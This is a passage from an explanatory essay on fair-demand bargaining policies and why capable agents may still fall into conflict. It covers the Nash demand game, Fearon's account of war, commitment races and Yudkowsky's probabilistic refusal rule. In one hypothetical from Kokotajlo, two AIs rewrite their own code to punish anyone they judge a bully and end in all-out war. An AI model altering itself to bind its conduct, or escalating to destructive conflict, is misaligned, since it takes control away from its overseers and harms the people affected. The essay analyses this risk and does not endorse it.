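# Fair-demand bargaining policies and the conditions under which they prevent conflict

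## Why agents who would all lose from conflict can still fail to agree

Two or more parties bargain when they can gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, and states bargain over territory. If they fail to agree, each party gets its disagreement outcome, which can be anything from walking away to open conflict. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. People and states fight even though conflict is almost never Pareto-efficient, because it uses up something they could have shared.

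One proposed remedy is a fair-demand policy, under which an agent demands a symmetric share and refuses unfair demands often enough that others gain nothing by making them. Writers on AI are interested in the policy because future AI systems may bargain with one another over very high stakes. Some think capable systems will bargain this way and so avoid conflict. Others reply that the policy works only under conditions that may not hold. Which side is right depends on why even agents who reason well find it difficult to agree.

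### Dividing a pie of 10

Two agents, A and B, can share a pie worth 10 units. Each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent receives what it demanded. If they add up to more, both receive the disagreement outcome of 0. This is the simplest form of the Nash demand game. It descends from John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), which modelled negotiation as a game in which each player chooses its moves alone.

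An agent's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other side does, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. Suppose B demands 10 − x. A gets whatever it demands up to x, and nothing if it demands more, so its best response is to demand exactly x. By the same reasoning, B's best response to x is 10 − x. This holds for every x between 0 and 10, so an even split is an equilibrium, and so are splits of 7 to 3 and 9.9 to 0.1. There is also one wasteful equilibrium, in which both agents demand the whole pie and get 0. Neither can do better by changing its own demand alone.

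A rational agent therefore demands whatever the other will leave, but this doesn't help an agent that does not know how much that will be. Nash wrote that such a game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). He tried to single out one of them by smoothing the game, so that demands slightly exceeding the total still have some chance of success, which falls towards zero as the excess grows. As the smoothing is reduced, the equilibria converge on the split that maximises the product of the two gains, here 5 to 5.

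Duman and Trockel showed that this result depends on a blur that treats both players alike. If the chance of being paid falls more slowly for A than for B, the same method selects a split that favours A. If A has a weight α between 0 and 1, the method picks the share x for A that maximises x^α(10 − x)^(1−α), which is x = 10α. A weight of 0.7 gives A 7 and B 3. Every split that gives both players something is the stable one for exactly one weight, so stability supports the even split only if we already assume symmetry.

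In the Ultimatum game, A proposes a split and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, both get 0. If B cares only about its own share and decides after seeing the offer, it accepts any positive amount, so A can keep nearly everything. If A knows in advance that B will refuse anything below 5, A does best to offer 5. B therefore gains a great deal from a credible threat to refuse low offers, even though carrying it out would leave both worse off.

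In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must either swerve or dare the other to swerve. With payoffs taken from the pie of 10 (A's first), it might look like this:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A dares** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to dare if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will dare. Neither wants the crash, but they disagree about who should give way.

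### Bargaining problems and collective action problems

Many discussions of cooperation start from a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2, although both would prefer 5. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on the risk of conflict between AI systems, argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that people too often have this kind of problem in mind when they predict that capable AIs will cooperate. He calls it a collective action problem, in which the players agree on the outcome they want and lack only a safe way to reach it.

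Conditional commitments, which are binding rules whose result depends on the other side's behaviour or commitments, can make cooperation stable. Suppose each player hands its choice to a program that contains its full bargaining rule and may take the other player's program as input. DiGiovanni cites a classic example by McAfee, a program that cooperates if the other player's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate and earn 5 each. If one player substitutes a different program, the other program defects and the player who switched earns 2 at most, so neither has a reason to switch. A trivial difference in the code also prevents cooperation, but later designs let a program cooperate once it has proved that the other will do so too.

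None of this settles how to divide a pie of 10. A can submit a program that takes 7 if B's program leaves 7, and otherwise fights. B can submit one that takes 5 if A's leaves 5, and otherwise fights. Either conditional commitment would reach a deal with a suitable partner, but together they produce conflict. For every x, there is a pair of matching programs that divides the pie into x and 10 − x, and neither side gains by departing from it. The game with programs therefore has the same range of equilibria as the simple demand game.

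DiGiovanni points out in a footnote that even the Prisoner's Dilemma can become a bargaining problem if the players can tie their moves to a shared lottery. With the payoffs above, A might refuse to cooperate unless B accepts a lottery in which A defects while B cooperates 40 per cent of the time. A would then expect 5.8 and B 3. Both amounts are better than the 2 each gets from mutual defection, so B has some reason to accept, but also some reason to hold out for 5 each.

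DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, posed by nature, from bargaining problems, posed by other agents. More capable agents can build better tools for reaching an outcome they all want, but greater capability is not similarly guaranteed to help when the obstacle is another agent that wants something else.

### Good choices beforehand, bad outcomes afterwards

Very capable agents can still fight, even when some deal would have left all of them better off. An agent's choice can be optimal before the fact (ex ante), meaning it was best given what the agent knew at the time, and still turn out worse than an alternative, so that it is not optimal after the fact (ex post).

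In the game of Chicken above, the drivers can crash even though both would lose from it. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will swerve. A's expected payoff is 7q from daring and 5q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 2q, from swerving, so daring is better whenever q is above 0.6. If each driver thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.7, each expects 4.9 from daring and 4.4 from swerving, so both dare and both get 0, though neither miscalculated. They can also crash when their beliefs about each other are accurate. In one equilibrium of this game, each driver dares with probability 0.4, and they crash 16 per cent of the time.

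DiGiovanni names two reasons capable agents can be uncertain about each other when they choose. They may have private information, and each may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

### Private information

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumed that the two sides were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what happens when states are rational but less well informed. He began by observing that if both sides suffer any losses from fighting, war is always inefficient after the fact, because they could have agreed to the same settlement without those losses.

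In his example, two sides can agree on how to divide $100 or go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. In whole dollars, that means any split in which one side gets between $31 and $69 and the other gets the rest. More generally, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the combined cost of the war.

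Now suppose each side is certain that it would win. Each values war at $80, and nobody can divide $100 so that both sides get $80. Agreement is also impossible whenever both sides put their chances of winning above 70 per cent, because each then insists on more than $50.

Fearon argued that two rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of how a conflict would go. If they disagree, each must know something the other does not, such as its own strength or its willingness to fight. They could pool what they know, find the range of deals that both prefer to conflict, and split it, but each side gains by misrepresenting its position.

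An example with invented numbers shows how private information can lead to war. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for part of $100. Both sides know that a war over the money would be an even contest and would cost A $20. War would cost B either $40, with probability 0.6, or $10, with probability 0.4, and only B knows which. A high-cost B will accept $10 rather than fight, while a low-cost B will accept no less than $40. If A demands $60, B will accept whatever its costs. If A demands $90, it gets that amount with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets a war worth $30 to it, for an average of $66. A therefore does better on average by demanding $90, even though this creates a 40 per cent chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because a high-cost B would make the same announcement. Fearon proved under broad conditions that if A cannot learn B's costs, and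 A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand involves some risk of war.

Fearon gives July 1914 as an example. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary for foreign affairs had already written that some "blustering" from St Petersburg was certain. A state can make its warnings more believable by taking on a burden, such as mobilising troops, but the most convincing signals are those that create a real danger of war. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence about both armies, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not just tell the Russians how good its forces were, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

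Private information makes conflict possible but not inevitable. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This fits the example above, where A makes the same demand whether or not war follows.

### The commitment race

Suppose the two sides could inspect each other completely and agree on the odds of a war. They might then divide the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, which DiGiovanni calls a "mock fight" deal. With even odds, each would get $50. But every other split in the range also leaves both sides better off than war. A can point out that B gains from accepting $31, and B can say the same to A. So even with full information, they are back in the demand game, where the even split is one candidate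 among many and the advantage goes to whoever can make a demand the other has to treat as fixed.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described what may follow. His argument concerns agents he calls "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use. These are agents that choose entirely on the basis of the expected consequences of their actions and attach no importance to history. In particular, they do not care whether someone's malicious behaviour in the past created the options they now face. The argument runs as follows:

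1. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is now the cheaper course. It does not resist merely because the other side had no right to make the threat. Kokotajlo calls these agents "cowards".
2. The same agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate, which also makes it a "bully".
3. If two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first can dictate terms. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other driver sees it happen.
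4. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, because once it learns of a commitment it will adapt to it.
5. An agent that commits early has had less time to think and to learn about the other side.
6. If both commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and neither can withdraw. Both steering wheels are on the road.

A commitment race is a situation in which each side has an incentive to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. "Before" here refers to the order in which an agent learns things and makes choices, not to clock time. If one agent commits on Monday and the other commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, the second agent is in the same position as if both had committed at the same moment.

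Reputation limits much of this in ordinary life. Kokotajlo notes that even an agent of this kind will not hand over its lunch money if doing so invites more bullying later. He thinks reputation has less effect when the stakes are very high or the agent does not expect to meet others who will hear that it gave in.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make a commitment that is likely to end badly. Each agent has a reason to wait and think but gains an advantage by committing early, even though the agents as a group would benefit from learning more first. In response to the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today, he notes that people do fight, especially where no authority restrains them. He adds that an AI could bind itself far more thoroughly than a person can, by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so.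 He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

Even patient, intelligent agents can get caught in the race. DiGiovanni considers agents that are "updateless", meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning facts that weaken their bargaining position. Such an agent doesn't need to rush, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. This prevents commitments made through oversight. But the other side's demand is itself a fact that weakens a bargaining position. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken, in which each dares if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Both may dare, because nothing ensures that they start from the same beliefs.

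Conditional commitments do not guarantee agreement either. An agent that can read its counterpart's program may still prefer a rule that ignores it, because a rule that yields to firm demands encourages the other side to make them. An unconditional commitment is a binding demand that stays the same whatever the other side does or has committed to, which leaves the other side to adapt.

### The proposal and its conditions

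A common answer is that an agent can stay out of the race by committing to ask for a fair share and, in DiGiovanni's words, to "reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are". He calls this the "Fair Policy", and "fair-demand policy" means the same thing here. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, as a supporter. Yudkowsky thinks a solution of this general kind should exist for bargaining, as it does for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

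DiGiovanni thinks that fair demands are generally less risky than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He denies that the policy is enough to guarantee it. For the sake of argument he grants that all agents who want a symmetric split have the same split in mind, an assumption that fails if they have different ideas of fairness. Even then, he argues, the policy solves the problem only if one of two things is true:

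- **Near-universal adoption.** Virtually all agents capable of entering high-stakes bargaining follow the policy. If they must commit before they can communicate, they would also need to share a decision procedure, the whole process by which an agent turns its evidence into a choice, and to reason that by choosing the policy they bring it about that their counterparts choose it too.
- **Counterparts who adapt.** The other agent chooses its own policy in the light of this one and gives its best response.

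He finds neither plausible as a general assumption. He points out that an agent who commits to the fair-demand policy refuses to adapt because it does not want to be exploited, and that a counterpart who demands more may refuse to adapt for the same reason.

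## How the policy makes unfair demands unprofitable

An agent with a fair-demand policy needs a rule for answering anyone who asks for more than a fair share. The Ultimatum game, played here for 10 dollars, is the easiest setting in which to work one out. Suppose that both players regard 5 dollars each as fair, and that A, the proposer, knows B's rule and gives its best response to it. (Agents that ignore the rule are a separate problem.)

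### Refusing everything below the fair share

Under the strict rule, B accepts 5 dollars or more and refuses anything less, so A's best offer is 5 dollars. As long as A offers that much, B loses nothing by following the rule, because B never has to refuse.

The policy works only if A believes that B would actually refuse an unfair offer. *Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?* (2023) describes a version in which A can make only two offers, one more generous than the other. It is a Nash equilibrium for A to make the generous offer and for B to accept only that one. But this equilibrium is not subgame perfect, which would require every planned move to still be in the agent's interest when the time comes to make it. Once A has made the low offer, B loses money by refusing it. B therefore needs something that commits it to refusing, such as a reputation it wants to keep or code it cannot change.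 The softer rules below have the same weakness.

The strict rule loses an agent money when someone makes a low offer anyway. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers two agents dividing 10 dollars, where one thinks the fair share is 5 dollars and the other thinks it is 4.99. If each refuses any offer below its own figure, they can lose the whole 10 dollars over a one-cent disagreement.

### Refusing just often enough

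Yudkowsky had described a way round this three years earlier, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times, in which two players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first player insists on defecting in one round while the second always cooperates, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky thinks the second player should refuse, because otherwise anyone who can read its code will offer it the same terms. But it can safely accept a bargain that gives the first player 11 and itself 10. Both get more than 8, but the first player still gets less than the 12 it could have had by cooperating.

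Some games have no bargain that gives both players less than their fair share. In the Ultimatum game, for example, B can only accept or reject A's offer, and no division of the 10 dollars leaves both players with less than 5. B can still make unfair offers unprofitable by accepting them at random, with a probability low enough that A's average payoff is less than 5 dollars.

To find the right probability, B needs three numbers, all of them payoffs to A:

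- d is what A gets if B accepts its demand.
- F is what A would get from the fair deal.
- D is what A gets if they reach no deal.

If B accepts with probability p, A expects pd + (1 − p)D. Overreaching does not pay if this is less than F, which means that

p < (F − D) / (d − D).

B therefore accepts with a probability p just under (F − D)/(d − D). The strict rule sets p to 0, which also satisfies the condition but destroys more value than necessary. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives (12 − 8)/(14 − 8), or two-thirds. A demander who insists on 14 then expects slightly less than 12, and the other player expects about 8.67, a little more than it would get by always refusing.

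Yudkowsky proposed a probabilistic rule of this kind in *Ultimatum Game* and later illustrated it in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction. Mikhail Samin (2024) quotes the passage in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Two children are dividing 12 sweets called jellychips, so an even split is 6 each. If one child proposes to keep 7 and leave 5, the other should accept with slightly less than 6/7 probability. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 chips and the responder about 4.3, whereas the strict rule would have left both with nothing. If the proposer tries to keep 8, the responder accepts with a probability slightly further below 6/8, so the proposer expects fewer chips from asking for 8 than from asking for 7.

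The children learn that a refusal is not retaliation. The responder does not want to hurt the proposer, who may have made an honest mistake about what was fair. It rolls a die and follows the result, and both know that it would have done the same with anyone.

The same calculation applies to the 10 dollars. If A demands 6, B accepts just under 5/6 of the time. If A demands 9, which leaves B with 1 dollar, B accepts just under 5/9 of the time, which is still more than half.

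Samin also applies the rule to Chicken. If neither driver swerves, they crash and each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is better for both, since it gives each driver 2 on average, and Samin takes this as the fair value. Suppose A has committed to driving straight. Here d is 5, F is 2 and D is −100, so B should swerve with a probability just below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If B swerves with a probability of 97 per cent, A expects 1.85, which is less than the 2 it would expect from the coin toss. B expects −3.97, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving but much better than the −100 it would get by never swerving.

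Other rules deter unfair offers too. A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting any offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so that B would take 4 dollars out of 10 40 per cent of the time. A's expected payoff is then highest when it offers half. But B would refuse half of all fair offers, which serves no purpose. B would also refuse more unfair offers than under Yudkowsky's rule, which accepts 83 per cent of 4-dollar offers rather than 40, and 55 per cent of 1-dollar offers rather than 10. Samin replied that no rule can accept more often than Yudkowsky's without becoming exploitable. This follows from the inequality, since at any higher probability A would expect more than F.

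### How large the margin should be

B's probability of accepting an unfair demand needs to be just under (F − D)/(d − D), because at exactly that value A expects the same payoff from an unfair demand as from a fair one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post pointed out that an indifferent agent might do anything, and imagined "pirates" who settle ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Refusing slightly more often gives even a pirate a reason to make a fair demand.

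Yudkowsky suggested raising the fraction to the power 1.01, so that B accepts a demand of d dollars with probability (5/d)^1.01. A's expected payoff is then 5 × (5/d)^0.01, which falls from 5 dollars for a demand of 5 to about 4.99 for a demand of 6 and 4.97 for a demand of 9, so asking for nearly everything costs A about 3 cents.

A penalty this small may not deter a careless or optimistic opponent. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using the rule in ordinary life, objected that publishing the chance of acceptance gives overconfident people an excuse to make low offers and hope for luck. Under the strict rule they couldn't hope for luck, because demanding 6 dollars would be certain to lose them 5.

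A larger margin is possible. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which puts Yudkowsky's idea into mathematical form, includes an example in which the other side loses 0.1 for every unit by which the refuser falls short of its own fair share. With the 10 dollars, B would accept a demand of 6 about 80 per cent of the time and a demand of 9 about 51 per cent of the time. A would expect 4.82 and 4.55 respectively, so it has a clearer reason to ask for 5. The drawback for B is more disagreement whenever A overreaches anyway. The right margin depends partly on how many other agents give in more easily.

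### What the rule guarantees

The table below gives the results for demands of 6 to 9 dollars. It uses the exact limit in each case, so the true chance of disagreement is slightly higher and both payoffs are slightly lower.

| A demands | B would receive | Chance that B accepts | A expects | B expects | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 83.3% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 71.4% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 28.6% |
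| 8 | 2 | 62.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 55.6% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 44.4% |

If B knows A's payoffs and carries out the rule, A cannot raise its expected payoff above F by demanding more than its fair share. This holds however large the demand is, whatever A's motives are, and whichever side committed first.

The rule guarantees neither agreement nor a fair share for B. If A demands 9 dollars, there is a 44 per cent chance that both get nothing. Compared with an even split, A loses almost nothing on average by overreaching, so B bears nearly the whole cost of the disagreements. When A demands 7 dollars, for example, refusals cost the two of them 2.86 dollars on average, and B's expected payoff is 2.86 dollars below its fair share. In the cases shown, B would get between 44 and 86 cents more on average in the immediate negotiation by accepting every demand. B gets something in return for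 giving up this money only if its willingness to do so leads others to make fairer demands.

In Chicken, the chance of a crash shrinks as A's loss from one grows. If A would lose a million instead of 100, B would need to drive straight only about three times in a million. But the formula does not include B's own losses. Suppose that A loses 100 in a crash and B loses 10,000. B still has to drive straight 3 per cent of the time to deter A, and so loses about 300 on average, when it could have swerved and lost only 1. An agent with much more to lose than its opponent may be unwilling to accept such losses, and its opponent may therefore doubt that it will follow the rule.

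### Refusals that look like threats

An agent who wants more than half can use the same formula to commit to refusing offers. Suppose B decides that A deserves only 2 dollars. B can set F = 2 and, if a division leaves A with d dollars, where d is more than 2, accept it with probability just under 2/d. A's best offer is then to give B 8 dollars.

*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many people there believe both that an agent should refuse unfair offers and that nobody should make threats or give in to them. Yet a promise to refuse 2 dollars fits those people's usual definition of a threat, because keeping it hurts the person who made it, and making it helps them only if the other side gives way. Some commenters replied that a refusal is not a threat if the wider culture regards it as legitimate. Another said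 that accepting unfair offers some of the time at least avoids destroying value out of spite.

Calling a refusal legitimate doesn't change anyone's payoffs, but A can change them by applying the rule too. Samin notes that if B will accept only 6 dollars or more, A can offer 6 just under 5/6 of the time and otherwise offer less, which B will refuse. B then expects less than 5 dollars and would have done better to accept an even split. By the same reasoning, if Yudkowsky thought someone had designed a robot to demand 9 dollars, he would offer it that much at most 55 per cent of the time. Either side can therefore make greed unprofitable, whoever moves first. But the rule protects whatever number an agent enters as F, so the agents need some other reason to enter the same one.

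### What the refuser has to know

Unlike most ways of comparing payoffs, the formula gives the same result whatever scale A uses. If A counts every dollar as two units, F, D and d all double and the fraction stays the same. B still needs to know how A's values for F, D and d compare, and A may have reasons to hide them.

Suppose the fair deal is worth 5 to A and disagreement is worth 0. A makes a demand that is worth 9 to it, but B believes it is worth only 6. B accepts 5/6 of the time, so A expects 9 × 5/6, or 7.5. If B had known the true value, it would have accepted only 5/9 of the time, and A would have expected 5. A therefore gains 2.5 by hiding how much it values its demand. In general, when disagreement is worth 0 to A, its expected payoff is F, the fair deal's value to A, multiplied by the demand's true value and divided by the value B believes it has. If B underestimates the value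 by 10 per cent, A expects about 5.56, so a margin of a few cents is too small to offset even a modest mistake.

It is safer, but wasteful, for B to overestimate what the demand is worth to A. If the demand is worth 6 to A but B thinks it is worth 9, A expects only 3.33 from making it, so A has no reason to overreach. But if A makes the demand anyway, they fail to agree 44 per cent of the time, when 17 per cent would have been enough to deter it.

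B can also be wrong about what A would lose from a disagreement. In Samin's version of Chicken, suppose A has a well-armoured car and would lose only 10 in a crash, but B still believes the figure is 100. B then swerves 97 per cent of the time, and A expects 4.55, more than twice the fair value. To keep A's expected payoff below the fair value, B should have swerved less than 80 per cent of the time. Under this rule, an agent planning to overreach wants to seem to have a lot to lose. In Fearon's account of war, states tend instead to pretend that they would lose little by fighting, so as to get better terms.

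A's outside options matter for the same reason. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that it does no good to offer a buyer a worse deal if the buyer can go next door and get the same offer again. Suppose A can take its demand for 9 dollars to a second responder if B refuses. The second responder follows the same rule, so A expects about 5 dollars from it. A's total expectation is therefore 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5, or about 7.22 dollars. B wrongly assumed that a refusal would leave A with nothing. A refusal leaves A with an expected 5 dollars, and with D = 5, the formula gives an acceptance probability of 0.

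Second offers can be exploited in the same way. Samin describes an agent that demands 9 dollars, gets it half the time, and proposes an even split whenever B refuses. On average, the agent gets 7 dollars and B gets 3. Samin advises refusing all early offers from someone who may improve them, explaining the policy, and using the probabilities only on an offer that is truly final. A commenter objected that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as when an alternative they were counting on turned out badly. B loses good deals if it never reopens the discussion, but if it does, others can pretend to have such reasons. The commenter could not think of a rule that avoided both problems.

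Payoffs can also differ from money. In the 2026 discussion, another commenter imagined a proposer so deep in debt that only 8 dollars or more could save it. To that proposer, 5 dollars is worth no more than 0, so any chance of getting 8 is better than a certain 5. If B treats dollars as payoffs, it accepts a demand for 8 five times in eight, and the proposer does better by demanding 8 than by demanding 5.

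Finally, the rule can deter A only if A expects B to follow it, even though the guarantee about A's expected payoff holds whether or not A has heard of the rule. One participant in the same discussion argued that if the proposer knows nothing about you, turning down 2 dollars only costs you 2 dollars. Another replied that the proposer does not need to be a perfect predictor, and that ordinary people can learn what to expect from someone they deal with repeatedly.

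An agent can also announce its policy. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how the head of a risk analytics team at a financial technology company did this before an annual review. The team head told their boss that they would stay with a probability of 100 per cent after the best rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent after a formal warning about performance. The rating was average, so the team head rolled a ten-sided die to decide, and the result was to stay. The boss didn't see the roll, and the company had thought it unnecessary to accept the team head's offer of a way to check the result. This shows that people can state such a policy and follow it. It is weak evidence that the policy deters anyone, because the percentages were not based on what a low rating would have been worth to the boss, and we don't know what rating the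 boss would have given otherwise.

These requirements are hard for AI systems to meet too. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) assumes that two AIs can make fully credible commitments and have no private information. DiGiovanni calls these simplifications and expects real systems to depart from both, though he doubts that this would change which measures against conflict look most promising. The probabilistic rule needs the assumption of no private information, because A can profit in the examples above only from what B doesn't know.

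Removing this incentive completely may require giving up some efficiency. Yudkowsky says he proposed his rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome and give agents no reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky's rule accepts some inefficiency so that agents gain nothing by exaggerating what they consider fair, but they can still gain by misrepresenting what a deal is worth to them.

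### When the payoffs are unknown

If B knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in. If B knows a little, he says, it can give in with a probability low enough to be sure of not rewarding the threat. Suppose B knows that a demand is worth between 6 and 9 to A. To be safe, B must assume 9 and accept just under 5/9 of the time. The more the demand might be worth, the less often B can accept, and if there is no upper limit, no probability above 0 is safe.

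This brings B back to the strict rule, under which every unfair demand that A does not withdraw ends in disagreement. Following this advice hurts B most where conflict is most destructive. In the Ultimatum game, B gives up a few dollars each time. In Chicken, B crashes every time instead of 3 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is −100 instead of −3.97.

B may not know whether anyone is making a demand. A commenter on Samin's post asked what a driver should do about a boulder rolling towards the car, since a boulder has no payoffs for the driver to calculate. Samin answered that the driver should swerve, unless someone sent the boulder because they expected drivers to swerve. Another commenter gave the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. Repossession is in the bank's interest whatever the owner does, so the bank is not making a threat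 in the relevant sense, and an owner who refuses on principle will lose the house.

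## When the two sides have different ideas of what is fair

A fair-demand policy stops others from profiting by asking for more than a fair share, but each agent must decide for itself what the fair share is. If two people divide 10 dollars and care only about how much money they get, the symmetric split is 5 dollars each. In most other bargains, the two sides want different things or can make different use of them, so more than one split could be called symmetric.

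Suppose A and B share a machine that is available for 20 hours. A earns one unit of payoff for every two hours it gets. B earns one unit for every hour, but has only 10 hours of work to do. If they fail to agree, neither gets any time and both earn 0. If x is A's payoff and y is B's, they can reach any outcome in which y is at most 10 and 2x + y is at most 20.

They could split the hours evenly, so that A earns 5 and B earns 10, written (5, 10). They could also give A 13.33 hours and B 6.67, so that each earns 6.67. Both splits are Pareto-efficient and both treat the agents alike in one respect, so agents instructed to "demand a symmetric share" wouldn't know which one to demand.

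### Four standards of fairness

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from any set of possible deals. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, set out four well-known ones. All four select Pareto-efficient outcomes, and all four are impartial, which means that it makes no difference which agent we call A and which B. They also agree with one another if the game is symmetric (the agents could swap payoffs in any outcome and still have a possible outcome) and the agents can toss a coin between deals. The machine is not a symmetric case, and there they disagree:

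| Solution | What it selects | Payoffs to A and B | Unaffected by the scale of payoffs | Unaffected by removing unchosen deals | Nobody loses from extra deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 5, 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each agent could gain | 6.67, 6.67 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whichever agent gains less | 6.67, 6.67 | No | Yes | Yes |
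| Utilitarian | The largest total payoff | 5, 10 | No | Yes | No |

An agent's payoffs describe which outcomes it prefers and which gambles it would take. Doubling all of them would describe the same preferences, so we cannot learn from the agents' choices whether one unit for A is worth as much as one unit for B. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both depend on that comparison. If we double A's payoffs, the egalitarian solution switches to an even split of the hours, although nothing about the machine or the agents has changed. If we triple them instead, the utilitarian solution gives A all 20 hours.

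The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid this problem, but each has a drawback that the other lacks. Suppose that B starts with an older program, which gets only a quarter as much out of each hour after the first 6.67. The game is then symmetric, and all four solutions give each agent 6.67. B now upgrades and gets full value from 10 hours. No deal has become worse for anyone, but the Nash solution cuts A's payoff from 6.67 to 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves A where it was. (It protects agents in this way only if the extra deals do not change the most that either side could gain, as is the case here.)

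Now suppose that a new regulation forbids A to use the machine for more than 14 hours. Neither solution gave A that much time, so the Nash solution stays at (5, 10). But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (5.83, 8.33), which leaves A worse off, because the most that A could gain has fallen from 10 to 7.

Reasonable agents can disagree about which of these drawbacks is worse. Yudkowsky avoided the question in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He assumed a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome, and asked how an agent that has this solution should act. He hoped that knowing how to use such a solution would help show what the solution should be.

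### How two fair agents end up in conflict

An agent's fair point is the Pareto-efficient outcome that it regards as fair. Suppose A's fair point is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B's is the Nash solution. A insists on 13.33 hours and B insists on 10, for a total of 23.33, but the machine has only 20 hours. If neither lowers its demand, both earn 0, and each believes that the other made the unfair demand.

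A and B would not clash if each favoured the other's standard. A would ask for 10 hours and B for 6.67, leaving 3.33 hours unused. Agents with different standards clash only when their combined claims exceed what is available, so an agent that picks the standard that suits it best makes a clash more likely. An outside observer could not distinguish that agent from one that came to the same standard honestly.

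In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs with this disagreement. Each thinks briefly about game theory, then alters its own code so that it will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference, and become locked into all-out war. Neither set out to exploit anyone. Their disagreement is so damaging because both fixed their standard, and the punishment for violating it, before they knew whom they would meet.

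Stastny and colleagues call this kind of problem normative disagreement. They have in mind companies or other actors that train AI systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a standard. In their simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and get nothing if they go to different ones. Bach gives them payoffs of (4, 1), Stravinsky gives them (2, 2), and tossing a coin to decide gives them (3, 1.5) on average. A recognised principle supports each choice, since Bach has the highest total, Stravinsky is best for the player who gets less, and the coin toss has the highest product of the two payoffs.

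Impartiality still rules out some demands. If the two concerts gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour the second, which has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off player with less. The second player could not plausibly defend a demand for it as fair.

The same researchers tested learning programs on such games, using two methods that usually produce cooperation. In one, each program takes into account how its actions affect what the other program learns. In the other, a program works out a cooperative plan by maximising a chosen measure of welfare, and punishes a partner that departs from the plan. The researchers then tested pairs that had trained together and pairs whose members had trained separately.

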